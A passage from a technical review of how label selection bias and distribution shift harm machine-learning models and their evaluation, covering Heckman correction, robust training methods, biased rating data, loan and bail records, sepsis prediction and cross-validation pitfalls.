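| APPNP, penalty only | 69.4% |
| APPNP, both | 71.3% |
| GCN with random labels | 79.8% |

The full method scored 10.7 points above GCN, but 2.8 of those points came from using APPNP as the base model, so the correction added 7.9. On Cora, the base model contributed most of the gain.

| Network | GCN's loss from clustered labels | Full method's gain over GCN | Part due to APPNP | Part due to correction | Gain from adding the penalty to GCN |
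|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 13.2 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Citeseer | 7.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.0 |
| PubMed | 19.2 | 10.7 | 2.8 | 7.9 | 6.4 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that their method removes at least 40% of the harm, which is true when the full method is compared with GCN. The last column gives a fairer estimate of the penalty's effect, because the model is the same throughout. The penalty recovered 15% of the loss on Cora, 26% on Citeseer and 33% on PubMed.

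Neither the penalty nor the weights add any labels, so the gains are evidence that a mismatch between labelled and unlabelled nodes caused part of the loss. A second matching method also supports this. It trains a classifier to tell labelled nodes from random ones and trains the network to make that classifier fail. In separate runs on PubMed, this method raised GCN's accuracy from 59.2% to 64.8%, and the penalty raised it to 67.5%. But the comparison does not include corrected training on randomly selected labels, where access to unlabelled nodes might also have helped, as the decorrelation method did.

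Matching can also hurt if the label affects selection. In abuse detection, the problem that motivated Zhu and colleagues, analysts might assemble a labelled set in which half the accounts are abusive, although only 1% of all accounts are. A network that separated abusive accounts perfectly would then have very different average features in the labelled set than across all accounts, and the penalty would push it to separate them less clearly. Keeping the class totals fixed stops the weights from changing the label frequencies, but it does not change what the penalty compares.

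### Selection on unrecorded facts

None of these methods can fully correct for selection on something the data do not contain, such as a loan officer's impression of an applicant. Heckman's correction can, if its assumptions hold. In symbols, its outcome and selection equations are

$$y = \beta x + \varepsilon, \qquad s = 1 \text{ if } \gamma z + u > 0$$

The error u covers unrecorded influences on selection, with a standard deviation of 1. The error ε covers unrecorded influences on the outcome, with standard deviation σ. Heckman assumed that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, so the average outcome among selected cases is

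$$E[y \mid x, z, s=1] = \beta x + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(\gamma z)}{\Phi(\gamma z)}$$

φ is the height of the normal curve at a given point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. Their ratio, φ/Φ, is called the inverse Mills ratio. It is large for people who were unlikely to be selected, because those who were selected anyway must have had something unrecorded that made their selection more likely.

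Suppose a lender wants to predict the profit on a loan, and that σ is $1,000 and ρ is 0.5. Applicants with an 84% chance of a loan have a ratio of 0.29, so the borrowers among them are on average $144 more profitable than all the applicants with the same files would have been. For those with a 16% chance, the ratio is 1.53 and the difference is $763. A model trained on borrowers alone would learn these differences as if they came from the files. Heckman's procedure estimates γ from all applicants, adds the ratio to the regression as an extra feature, and leaves the ratio out when predicting for new applicants.

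The selection equation should include a variable that affects selection but not the outcome. A lender could use the strictness of the officer who happened to handle each application. *Using instruments for selection to adjust for selection bias in Mendelian randomization* explains that without such a variable, the ratio can be nearly a linear combination of the other features, so the regression cannot separate its effect from theirs. The correction would then depend almost entirely on the shape of the assumed distribution, which the lender can't check for applicants it turned down.

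*Heckman imputation models for binary or continuous MNAR outcomes and MAR predictors* describes a version of the method for yes-or-no labels. One hidden score determines the label and another determines selection, again with jointly normal errors.

Kahng, Do and Zhong (2023), in *Domain Generalization via Heckman-Type Selection Models*, apply the idea to training data from several domains, such as different hospitals. They treat each domain as a non-random sample of one population, where the chance of belonging to a domain is related to both the features and the outcome. They train a model to learn these chances together with the outcome, aiming for low error across the whole population, including domains absent from training. Heckman's correction needs information about the cases that a given domain did not select, and cases from the other domains can help to supply it.

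Kahng and colleagues proved that their method can have a lower expected loss than ordinary training under certain regularity conditions, and reported good results in simulations and on benchmark data. The simulations test the method where its assumptions are true. Success on a benchmark is weaker evidence that unrecorded selection caused the original errors, since a method can help even if its assumptions about how the data arose are wrong. The method also has no guarantee for a new hospital whose patients come from a different population.

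Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, use constraints from medical knowledge to help make up for missing test results. Their Bayesian model is for cases where disease status is known only for tested patients, who may differ from untested patients in recorded and unrecorded ways.

### Comparing robust training methods

Jiang and Teney compared ordinary training with four alternatives on hundreds of resampled data sets that differed in spurious correlation, label shift, covariate shift and sample size. Two of the alternatives change the data: oversampling repeats examples from small groups, and undersampling discards examples from large ones. The other two change the training objective. GroupDRO puts more weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and logit adjustment makes the model classify rare groups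 with a wider margin.

The table gives the average error in the worst group. In each case the researchers trained only a linear classifier, on features from a pretrained image network, either ResNet18 or CLIP. MetaShift contains photographs of cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors.

| Training method | CelebA, ResNet18 | CelebA, CLIP | MetaShift, ResNet18 | MetaShift, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.8% | 49.1% | 47.1% | 35.6% |
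| Oversampling | 52.4% | 45.8% | 45.1% | 33.2% |
| GroupDRO | 52.5% | 45.7% | 45.0% | 33.4% |
| Logit adjustment | 53.1% | 41.4% | 40.5% | 28.0% |
| Undersampling | 49.8% | 41.6% | 40.1% | 28.3% |
| Best method for each data set | 44.9% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 24.5% |

Ordinary training had the highest average error in every column. Undersampling beat oversampling by 4 to 5 points in three columns and by 2.6 in the fourth, even though it discards data. Oversampling repeats examples, which is equivalent to giving them larger weights, and Jiang and Teney trained every model to convergence. The result therefore fits the evidence that weighting loses its effect as training continues and discarding data does not.

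No single method was best in every setting, as Guo and colleagues also found on graphs. Undersampling tended to do best when the shift was severe and the sample was not too small, since it leaves too little data when examples are few. Logit adjustment was better for small samples with large shifts, and GroupDRO needed plenty of data and a fairly large shift. When the shift was mild, ordinary training or oversampling was usually good enough.

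The last row of the table overstates what a modeller could gain from choosing the method well, because it shows the lowest of five partly random errors, selected after the fact. Jiang and Teney also trained a model to choose a method in advance, based on the size of a data set and the strength of its shifts. Replacing ordinary training with the best fixed method lowered the error by 7 to 8 points, and using the model's choices instead lowered it by a further 0.8 to 2.3 points. Both steps require knowing, or estimating well, which group each training example belongs to.

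The features can matter more than the choice among these methods. On online comments, the worst-group error of the best method for each data set averaged 53.7% with features from BERT, a pretrained language model, and 19.4% after BERT was fine-tuned on comments from the same collection. On MultiNLI, the fine-tuned features lowered the error only from 55.9% to 54.2%.

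## Evidence from data that people or institutions selected

A researcher who imposes a bias knows the selection rule and still has the labels it excluded. When listeners, lenders or judges do the selecting, researchers usually have neither. A few data sets include a second set of labels, collected at random from roughly the same population. These data sets allow the cleanest comparisons available for real selection, although even they don't completely isolate its effect.

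### Songs that listeners chose to rate

LaunchCast, Yahoo!'s internet radio service, let listeners rate songs from one to five stars and used the ratings to decide what to play. In 2006, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues asked its users to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000 (*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, 2012). Of the 35,786 participants, 5,400 had already rated at least ten songs on the list through ordinary use of the service.

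Four- and five-star ratings were far rarer for randomly selected songs than for songs that listeners chose to rate. In about 1,700 cases, the same person rated the same song both in the survey and by choice. The two ratings agreed well, so the gap did not arise because people answered differently in a survey.

Listeners also said how often they rated different kinds of songs. For songs they loved, 94% answered "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. In a later paper in *Recommender Systems*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) point out that rating a song was the only way to influence the station. Listeners therefore had a reason to rate songs they hated but not songs they felt neutral about.

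Marlin and colleagues compared the two kinds of rating for 400 listeners to estimate how likely an opinion was to appear in the ordinary data. The chance was 22.5% if the listener would give the song five stars, 6.3% for four, 2.7% for three, 1.1% for two and 1.4% for one. At these rates, if all five opinions were equally common, 66% of the recorded ratings would be five stars.

LaunchCast probably seldom played songs that a listener was likely to hate, which could explain the very low figure for one-star songs. Most people in the survey said they rated songs they hated, but the question was about songs they had heard, so the two results need not conflict. If so, both the listeners' choices and the software's song selection affected which songs were rated.

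To measure the effect on predictions, they trained a model on about 218,000 ordinary ratings from 10,000 users and tested it on 50,000 ratings of random songs. The model groups users with similar tastes into clusters. At best, its predictions were wrong by an average of 1.21 stars, compared with 0.71 stars for a version that also used the estimated selection probabilities. Giving the ordinary model more clusters improved its fit to the training ratings but slightly increased its error on random songs, as we would expect when selection depends on the label.

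The 0.71 is a best case because it required random ratings from 400 people. When the model had to estimate the selection probabilities, with the earlier estimates only as a guide, it still beat the ordinary version but was far from 0.71. It tended to converge on a solution in which almost every missing rating was a two.

Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, tested five models on randomly selected songs and on songs that listeners had chosen to rate. On the random songs, the two models that accounted for selection had clearly lower errors than the other three. On the songs listeners had chosen, the ordinary clustering model, which did not account for selection, beat both. Anyone who tested only on held-out ratings of songs that listeners had chosen would have picked the wrong model for predicting what people think of songs they haven't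 rated.

### Coats that shoppers chose to look at

Schnabel and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, built a smaller data set of the same type. They asked 290 online workers to browse a mock shop with 300 coats and find the one they most wanted to buy. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random.

Schnabel and colleagues used matrix factorisation, which represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. They trained it on the self-chosen ratings, with and without weights to correct for selection, and tested it on the random ones. They did the same with the Yahoo! songs.

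| Data and model | Self-chosen ratings for training | Average error, selection ignored | Average error, selection modelled or weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! songs, clusters (Marlin and colleagues) | About 218,000 | 1.21 stars | 0.71 stars |
| Yahoo! songs, matrix factorisation (Schnabel and colleagues) | Over 300,000 | 1.15 stars | 0.81 stars |
| Coats, matrix factorisation (Schnabel and colleagues) | 6,960 | 0.92 stars | 0.86 stars |

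The correction helped much less with the coats. Selection may have been milder there, since shoppers had to rate 24 coats whether they liked them or not. The weights were also estimated differently. For the songs, Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random ratings to estimate how selection depended on the rating itself. For the coats, they estimated selection from recorded facts about the shopper and the coat, which would miss any effect of personal taste beyond those facts.

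These gains show that selection caused at least part of the error on the random items, but they don't measure the whole harm. Measuring it would require training one model on self-chosen ratings and another on the same number of random ones. The closest comparison is in *AutoDebias* (2021), where the random training set was much smaller. Its results show that a large biased sample can be more useful than a small unbiased one. On the Yahoo! songs, matrix factorisation had an AUC of 0.727 when trained on self-chosen ratings and 0.573 when trained on random ones. On the coats, the figures were 0.747 and 0.580. The paper attributes the lower scores to overfitting, because the method has to estimate several numbers for every user and a small random sample contains very few ratings from each.

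A test on self-chosen items does not always overstate a model's performance. Khatami, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Offline Evaluation*, trained a model on the self-chosen coat ratings to predict whether a shopper would give a coat at least four stars, then tested it both on coats the shoppers had chosen and on coats they had not.

| Measure | Self-chosen coats | Random coats |
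|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.751 | 0.791 |
| Precision (share of predicted likes that were right) | 45.4% | 66.4% |
| Recall (share of actual likes that the model found) | 69.8% | 22.1% |

Testing on self-chosen coats understated the model's AUC and precision but greatly overstated its recall. One likely reason for the lower AUC is that shoppers mostly look at coats that might suit them, which are hard to tell apart, whereas a random selection includes many that are obviously wrong. The precision and recall figures imply that for every 100 coats the shoppers liked, the model predicted about 154 likes among the self-chosen coats but only 33 among the random ones, so it missed most of the random coats they liked.

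The two data sets are old and small, but researchers still depend on them. *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026) uses both, along with KuaiRec, whose test set covers 1,411 users and 3,327 items. Ratings of random items are expensive to collect, and showing customers random products will annoy some of them.

### Loans granted at random

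Random labels cost a lender more, because many of the people it would normally reject will not repay. Kozodoi and co-authors obtained randomly labelled data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. Monedo had accepted 39,579 applicants with its usual scoring model and rejected 18,047. It had also lent to 1,967 people without scoring them, to build an unbiased test set. According to the paper, only Banasik, Crook and their colleagues had similar data before.

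Of the borrowers the scoring model accepted, 39% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 66% of those accepted at random.

Selection within these files cannot explain the whole gap. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants had defaulted, the default rate among scored applicants would have been only 58%. The files may omit many rejections, because their acceptance rate is 69% and the paper puts Monedo's historical rate at 20–40%. At an acceptance rate of 30%, a default rate of 78% among rejected applicants would produce the 66% default rate. The random loans may also have come from a worse period or a different mix of customers, in which case the gap would not be due to selection alone.

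Kozodoi and co-authors examined how selection affected the model itself by fitting one logistic regression to accepted applicants and another to the random sample. Some of the weights differed in size, and at least one had the opposite sign. The model fitted to the random sample did better on all four measures when tested on randomly accepted applicants whom neither model had trained on, even though its training sample was small.

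This is the opposite of the result in *AutoDebias*, where the small random sample did worse. Logistic regression has far fewer parameters than matrix factorisation, so it needs fewer labels before the quality of the sample matters more than its size. The comparison also favours the model trained on the random sample because its training and test cases came from the same batch of loans. Any difference between that batch and the rest of Monedo's business would have hurt the other model's results.

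The main experiments used a stronger model that combines many decision trees. Trained on accepted applicants alone, it had an AUC of 0.798 on the random sample. The table compares ways of dealing with the rejected applicants. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepted the safest-looking 20–40% of applicants.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
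|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Assume they would all have defaulted | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Heckman's correction, in two steps | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Weight the accepted applicants | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Predict outcomes for a chosen few | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The last method is a cautious form of self-training. It leaves out the rejected applicants who are least like the borrowers, and also those who are most like them, because the most similar applicants add little. It was the only method with a clear benefit, though a modest one.

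The corrections may have removed only part of the harm. In a simulation where Kozodoi and co-authors knew every applicant's outcome, selection lowered the AUC by 0.059 and their method recovered 36% of that. If it recovered the same share at Monedo, the loss there would have been about 0.05. This estimate could be wrong if real applicants differ from simulated ones.

Monedo's approvals were fully automatic, so selection probably depended mostly on recorded features. That may be why Heckman's correction, which is designed for selection on unrecorded facts, made so little difference. In the simulations, it outperformed the other method only when staff overrode more than a fifth of the scoring model's decisions for reasons missing from the data. A bank whose loan officers have more discretion might get different results from the same corrections.

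Selection harmed the evaluation of the model more visibly than its training. When Kozodoi and co-authors estimated the AUC from accepted applicants only, the estimate was typically off by 0.12, several times the difference between most of the methods in the table. A lender using that estimate could easily choose the wrong method or acceptance rate.

### Bail and the leniency of judges

An American judge who decides on bail must predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. Courts do not release defendants at random, and they learn the outcome only for those they release. Judges also see things that the records leave out, such as how the defendant behaves in the courtroom, so selection may depend on both the features and the label.

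*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, even in characteristics that nobody recorded. A lenient judge's records then contain outcomes for some of the people a stricter judge would have jailed.

Suppose two judges each get 1,000 defendants. The lenient one releases 900, of whom 180 fail to return to court, and the strict one releases 700, of whom 105 fail. If the lenient judge would have released everyone the strict one did, the extra 200 people released account for 75 failures, a rate of 37.5%, compared with 15% for the other 700. A model trained only on the strict judge's cases would have no outcome data for anyone like those 200.

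The same records allow a fair comparison between a model and the strict judge, using a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call contraction. The method takes the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and counts the 200 with the highest predicted risk as jailed. If 80 of the remaining 700 failed to return, using the model would have released as many people as the strict judge did, with 25 fewer failures. The method needs no guesses about missing outcomes, because the lenient judge released all 900 defendants and the records show who returned.

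No one knows how many of the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed would have failed if released. It could be anywhere from none to all of them, so the failure rate for all 1,000 defendants could be anywhere from 18% to 28%. The method also cannot test a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge does, or one that would release someone that judge jailed. And if cases are not assigned at random, a judge may look lenient only because the defendants are less risky.

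*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) applied this reasoning to 758,027 defendants in New York City. In one simulation, following a model's predictions cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. In another, it cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants the model rated in the riskiest 1%.

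Those results concern whether a model can improve on judges, not how much selection degrades the model. A model can beat the judges and still be worse than one trained on a random sample of defendants, but without such a sample, nobody can measure the difference. The bail studies are therefore good evidence that missing outcomes matter for evaluation, but much weaker evidence than the loan or song data about the harm to training.

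### A sepsis model in a new hospital

The comparison is even weaker when a model moves to a new place. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021). At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed two thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

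Training on an unrepresentative set of hospitals may explain some of the drop in AUC at Michigan, but several other things changed at the same time. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the two tests partly measured different outcomes. Michigan's patients may also have been harder to rank. If a hospital treats mostly very ill people, their risks are closer together, and the AUC falls even if the model's prediction for each patient is as good as before.

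Doctors' actions also enter the record that a sepsis model uses. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a model on more than 77,000 stays at a Michigan hospital. The AUC was 0.62 when they counted all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. It dropped to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also excluded predictions made after doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics. Much of the model's apparent skill came from records of doctors acting on their own suspicions.

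A model that relies on when doctors order tests can fail in a new hospital simply because doctors there order them at a different stage. Label selection may also contribute, since untested patients are less likely to get a diagnosis, but the two effects can't be separated using the published AUCs. To isolate the effect of selection, a researcher would have to keep the hospital, the definition and the period fixed, and compare a model trained on the usual labels with one trained on patients tested at random.

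### Dividing a real drop into two parts

When labels from the target are available, it is possible to ask how much of a drop comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. Write p(x) and q(x) for the shares of cases with features x in the training and target distributions, and R_p(x) and R_q(x) for the model's error on those cases in each. The generalisation gap is then

$$\sum_x \big[q(x)-p(x)\big]R_p(x) \;+\; \sum_x q(x)\big[R_q(x)-R_p(x)\big]$$

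The first sum is the effect of the new mix and the second is the effect of the new relation.

Suppose 80% of the patients in the training data are mild cases, with an error of 10%, and the rest are severe cases, with an error of 30%. The overall error is 14%. In a new hospital, half of the patients are severe cases, and the error is 15% for mild cases and 45% for severe ones, or 30% overall. By the formula, the mix accounts for 6 points of the 16-point increase in error and the relation for 10. If we change the relation first and the mix second, however, the mix accounts for 9 points and the relation for 7.

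In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) avoid choosing an order by comparing the two relations only on the kinds of case that are common in both distributions. They count the rest of the gap as a change in the mix. They also do not have to estimate errors for kinds of case that one data set hardly contains.

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined five tabular data sets, including income records from different American states. They found that changes in the relation between inputs and labels were the most common type of shift, although most research on robust methods had concentrated on changes in the mix of inputs. Chen and Xia (2026) similarly found that concept shift, a change in that relation, was the main cause of failure in their enzyme study.

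If that pattern holds widely, importance weights based on features alone will often leave most of a real performance drop uncorrected. But a change in the relation between features and labels is not in itself evidence of label selection. Two states can have different wages for the same job and education even if both publish complete records. Even when selection is the cause, how much of the drop is attributed to a change in the features and how much to a change in the relation depends on which features the data set records, because selection on an unrecorded feature can look like a change in the relation.

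## Tests that reveal or hide the damage

Few modellers have a set of cases chosen at random for labelling, like Monedo's. Most set aside a random part of their labelled data as a hold-out, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the hold-out. Although the split is random, every case in the hold-out has already been selected for labelling, so the hold-out follows the training distribution. Accuracy on it is weak evidence of accuracy on the kinds of case that rarely get labels.

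### Why a random hold-out inherits the bias

Fan and Davidson (2006), in *ReverseTesting*, pointed out that even a perfect model can get a misleading score. Let r(x) be a model's error on cases with features x, and let p(x) and q(x) again be the shares of such cases in the training and target distributions. If only the features affect selection, the error on a large hold-out approaches the sum on the left, but the modeller wants the sum on the right:

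$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x) \qquad\qquad \sum_x q(x)\,r(x)$$

A larger hold-out gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Selection can also change which model looks best. Suppose one model gets 10% of group A and 30% of group B wrong, while a second gets 15% of each group wrong. If the groups are equally common in the target population, the first model's target error is 20% and the second's is 15%. In a hold-out with 90% of its cases from A, the first model's error is 12% and the second's is still 15%, so the modeller would pick the first, which is worse on the target. This happens whenever A makes up more than 75% of the hold-out. In the earlier example of a straight line fitted to a curve, the line with the lowest training error also had the highest error on the target.

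Ten-fold cross-validation splits the labelled data into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. Leave-one-out validation does the same with single examples. Both make better use of scarce labels than a single held-out set, but all their test cases come from the selected data.

Fan and Davidson tested cross-validation and leave-one-out validation on five small public data sets. They sorted the training records by the first feature, deleted the first quarter and left the test records unchanged. With four learning methods per data set, there were 30 pairs of models to rank. Cross-validation ranked 17 pairs correctly and leave-one-out validation ranked 15, the number expected from guessing. The accuracy estimates were off by about 6 percentage points on average. The table gives the two data sets with the largest errors.

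| Learning method | Wine, cross-validation | Wine, test | Iris flowers, cross-validation | Iris flowers, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 72.2% | 55.6% | 92.9% | 92.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 75.3% | 55.6% | 94.0% | 88.0% |
| Logistic regression | 71.6% | 72.2% | 93.9% | 84.0% |
| Support vector machine | 77.7% | 66.7% | 86.9% | 66.0% |

On the wine data, logistic regression ranked last in cross-validation but first in the test. On two other data sets, of breast tumours and votes, cross-validation understated the accuracy of all four methods, so a modeller can't correct for the bias by subtracting a safety margin from the cross-validation accuracy.

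These results are less solid than they appear from the totals. All the test accuracies for wine are multiples of one eighteenth, so the test set may have contained as few as 18 wines. If so, logistic regression beat the support vector machine by a single wine. Fan and Davidson also did not run cross-validation on random samples of the same size for comparison, and it would have misranked some pairs there too.

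The two larger data sets came from a charity's mailings and from credit card transactions. On these, cross-validation ranked 7 of 12 pairs of classifiers correctly. On the card data, where the score was the money recovered from fraud minus the cost of investigations, naive Bayes came second in cross-validation and last in the test. But the test month followed the training months, so changes over time may have contributed to its drop in rank.

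Odonnat and colleagues made the missing comparison with random labels by running leave-one-out validation on the handwritten digits, mushrooms and proteins, with nine draws of biased labels and nine of random ones. On all three data sets, the biased labels gave higher leave-one-out accuracy, even though they lowered accuracy on the separate test set by 16 to 27 points. Someone using leave-one-out validation to choose between the two ways of labelling would therefore have picked the biased one. The biased labels may have scored higher because the unusual examples that their rule favoured are easy to tell apart from the other classes.

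### A design that isolates the effect

Researchers who have labels for the whole population can measure the harm directly. They train the same model on a biased sample and on a random sample with the same number of labels, then test both versions of the model on the same unbiased test set. They do this at several strengths of bias and repeat each comparison with newly drawn samples.

Each part of the design rules out another explanation for the loss of accuracy. If the number of labels changes along with the bias, as in the NELL experiment, a shortage of data could account for the loss. If different models are trained on the biased and random samples, as in some of the graph comparisons, differences between the models can affect the result. Without a random sample, there is no way to tell how accurate the model would have been without the bias. Testing only one strength of bias can't show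 whether the harm grows steadily or appears only near the extreme.

Repeated draws matter because accuracy can vary widely from one biased sample to another. In the experiments by Odonnat and colleagues, accuracy varied more between runs with biased labels than between runs with random ones on all 13 data sets. On the mushroom data, the standard deviation was 7.3 points with biased labels and 1.6 with random ones. A researcher who drew only one biased sample could easily have found a loss of 20 points or of 34.

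Nine draws were plenty to establish a loss on the mushrooms, where the average was 27 points with a standard error of about 2.5 points if the runs were independent. They were too few for Splice, a set of DNA sequences, where the average loss was 3.0 points with a standard error of 2.0. Reducing that standard error to one point would take about 37 draws of each kind. Using the same test cases for both samples in each draw also helps, because an unusually hard test set then lowers both scores.

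The result also depends on the validation data, which researchers use to choose a model's settings or decide when to stop training. If the validation set is biased, the measured harm includes any error added by choosing a worse model. With the two models above, a modeller would choose the one with a target error of 20% over the one with 15%. An unbiased validation set removes this added error and isolates the effect of the training examples, but it gives researchers target labels that most modellers lack. Comparing results from both validation sets would show how much of the loss comes from model selection.

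Researchers also need to decide whether to include the test cases, without their labels, in training. On the citation networks, Fan, Wang and colleagues withheld the test papers until testing, while Zhu and colleagues used the whole graph during training. A lender scoring a fixed set of old applications would have those cases available during training, but a lender building a model for next year's applicants would not. A correction that adapts to particular unlabelled cases may work less well on new ones.

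Even a careful version of this design measures only the harm from the selection rule that the researchers imposed. Real selection may depend on facts missing from their data, and they can't impose a rule that uses those facts.

### How averages mislead

Even an unbiased test set is misleading if the researcher looks only at average accuracy. For example, a shortcut might work for 95% of training cases but only 60% of target cases. One model gets 70% of cases right where the shortcut works and 60% where it fails. A second model, which relies more on the shortcut, gets 90% and 50% right.

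| Model | Training distribution | Target, average | Target, where the shortcut fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 69.5% | 66% | 60% |
| Relies on the shortcut | 88% | 74% | 50% |

The second model is better on average in both distributions and worse for two fifths of the target population.

Researchers often compare many models in this way, plotting accuracy on the target against accuracy on the training distribution. On many benchmarks the points lie close to a rising line, a pattern that Miller and co-workers called "accuracy on the line" in 2021. The definition first passes each accuracy through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal curve, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The pattern holds if every model f satisfies

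$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{training accuracy of } f) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy of } f)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for one number a and a small tolerance ε. If a is positive, models that do better on the training distribution also do better on the target. Some researchers took the pattern as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together across a whole target dataset, the trend can reverse within part of it. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each of several benchmarks, then searched the target data for a subset of preset size on which the correlation between the two accuracies was as low as possible. They chose the subset with some models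 and measured the correlation with others, to avoid fitting the quirks of particular models.

| Target data | Correlation on all cases | Share of cases in the subset | Correlation on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 0.86 | 77% | −0.60 |
| Wildlife photographs from a new camera location | 0.89 | 16% | −0.77 |
| Sketches of objects, after training on other styles | 0.81 | 8% | −0.33 |

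The result varied a lot between benchmarks. For the sketches, the correlation had risen to about zero by the time the subset covered 60% of the cases. For online comments, a subset with a correlation of −0.3 could include about half the test set.

Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets were not simply the hardest cases. The selected wildlife photographs looked different from typical training pictures and included partly hidden animals and infrared images, while those left out tended to show the animal in daylight and in the centre of the frame. The pattern was weaker but still present when the models that chose the subset had different architectures from the models used to test it.

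A correlation of −0.60 gives the direction of the trend but not its size, so it does not mean that better models do much worse on most patients. A better model could lose one point on 77% of the X-rays and gain ten on the rest, which would raise its average by about 1.5 points.

Differences in labelling are another possible cause, besides spurious correlations. If the new hospital system labelled some conditions differently from the others, a model that had learned the original labels well would disagree with the new ones more often. The check on the most misclassified cases does not fully exclude this, because nearly all models get those cases wrong, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. None of these benchmarks imposed a known selection of labels, so the finding is more a reason for caution about averages than a measurement of selection bias.

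### Worst-group accuracy and its limits

The usual remedy for a misleading average is to report accuracy for each group and take the lowest figure. In the table above, worst-group accuracy would fall from 60% to 50% and expose the problem. This method requires knowing which group each test case belongs to. That is easy in Waterbirds, whose creators chose the backgrounds, but most data sets record only some of the characteristics that a model could use as shortcuts.

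For the X-rays, the available records may do little to identify the harmful subset. One category of lung-lining abnormalities appeared in 68% of the subset and 61% of the full test set, so dividing patients by that category would barely separate the subset from everyone else. Salaudeen and colleagues also asked AI models to describe what distinguished the subsets in several collections of ordinary pictures, but the descriptions were unreliable.

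Accuracy estimates for small groups are noisy. With 25 test cases, a group's accuracy has a standard error of 8 percentage points if the true figure is 80%. Among ten such groups, all with a true accuracy of 80%, the lowest observed accuracy would average about 67%. A researcher could mistake that low score for evidence of harm, or prefer one method over another because its worst group scored higher by chance.

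Finally, worst-group accuracy covers only groups with labelled test cases. LendingClub's loan data has no repayment outcomes for applicants below the company's minimum credit score, so it can't be used to measure accuracy for that group.

### Which measures go wrong without unbiased labels

Some measures of performance may still be correct when only the selected cases have labels. Corbin and colleagues simulated 10,000 cases and scored them with a model that gave the true probability of every label. They then hid labels in five different ways, using the same model each time, with a true AUC of 0.84 and a true precision of 75%.

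| Cases more likely to have labels | Observed AUC | Observed precision | Observed calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labels hidden at random | 0.84 | 75% | Correct |
| Those with features that make them hard to classify | 0.68 | 63% | Correct |
| Those with features that make them easy to classify | 0.91 | 85% | Correct |
| Negatives, twice as likely as positives | 0.84 | 61% | Model seems to overstate risk |
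| Positives, twice as likely as negatives | 0.84 | 86% | Model seems to understate risk |

A model is well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the cases to which it gives a 30% risk turn out positive. Calibration depends on the label's probability given the features, which does not change when selection depends only on the features. The AUC depends on how the model's scores are distributed among positives and among negatives, and selection based only on the label does not change those distributions. If selection depends on both the features and the label, it can distort either measure.

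The calibration results apply to a model that was correct to begin with. A model trained on the selected labels would learn their bias, and could still appear perfectly calibrated when tested on the selected cases.

Corbin and colleagues also weighted each labelled case by the inverse of its probability of having a label, which restored the correct values in all five scenarios. They had set these probabilities themselves, but a hospital would have to estimate them, and methods for real data differ in how they do this.

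### Ranking models with unlabelled target cases

Fan and Davidson's own method uses the features of the target cases and avoids estimating selection probabilities. To compare two models, the modeller has each one label the target cases, trains new models on each set of labels, and tests the new models on the original training data, where the true labels are known. Better labels should produce better new models. On the 30 pairs from the small data sets, the method was right 25 times, wrong twice and undecided three times. It ranked all 12 pairs correctly on the donation and card data.

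The last step still relies on the selected labels, which can favour a shortcut. In the earlier example, the background matched the animal in 95% of the labelled photographs. If one model used the background, a new model trained on its labels could learn the same rule and score 95% on the original data. If another model recognised shapes with 90% accuracy, a new model trained on its labels would score about 90%. The method would rank the background model higher, although it is right only half the time in the target population. Even when the ranking is correct, the modeller cannot tell from it how accurate either model is.

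### Correcting for missing labels and a new population

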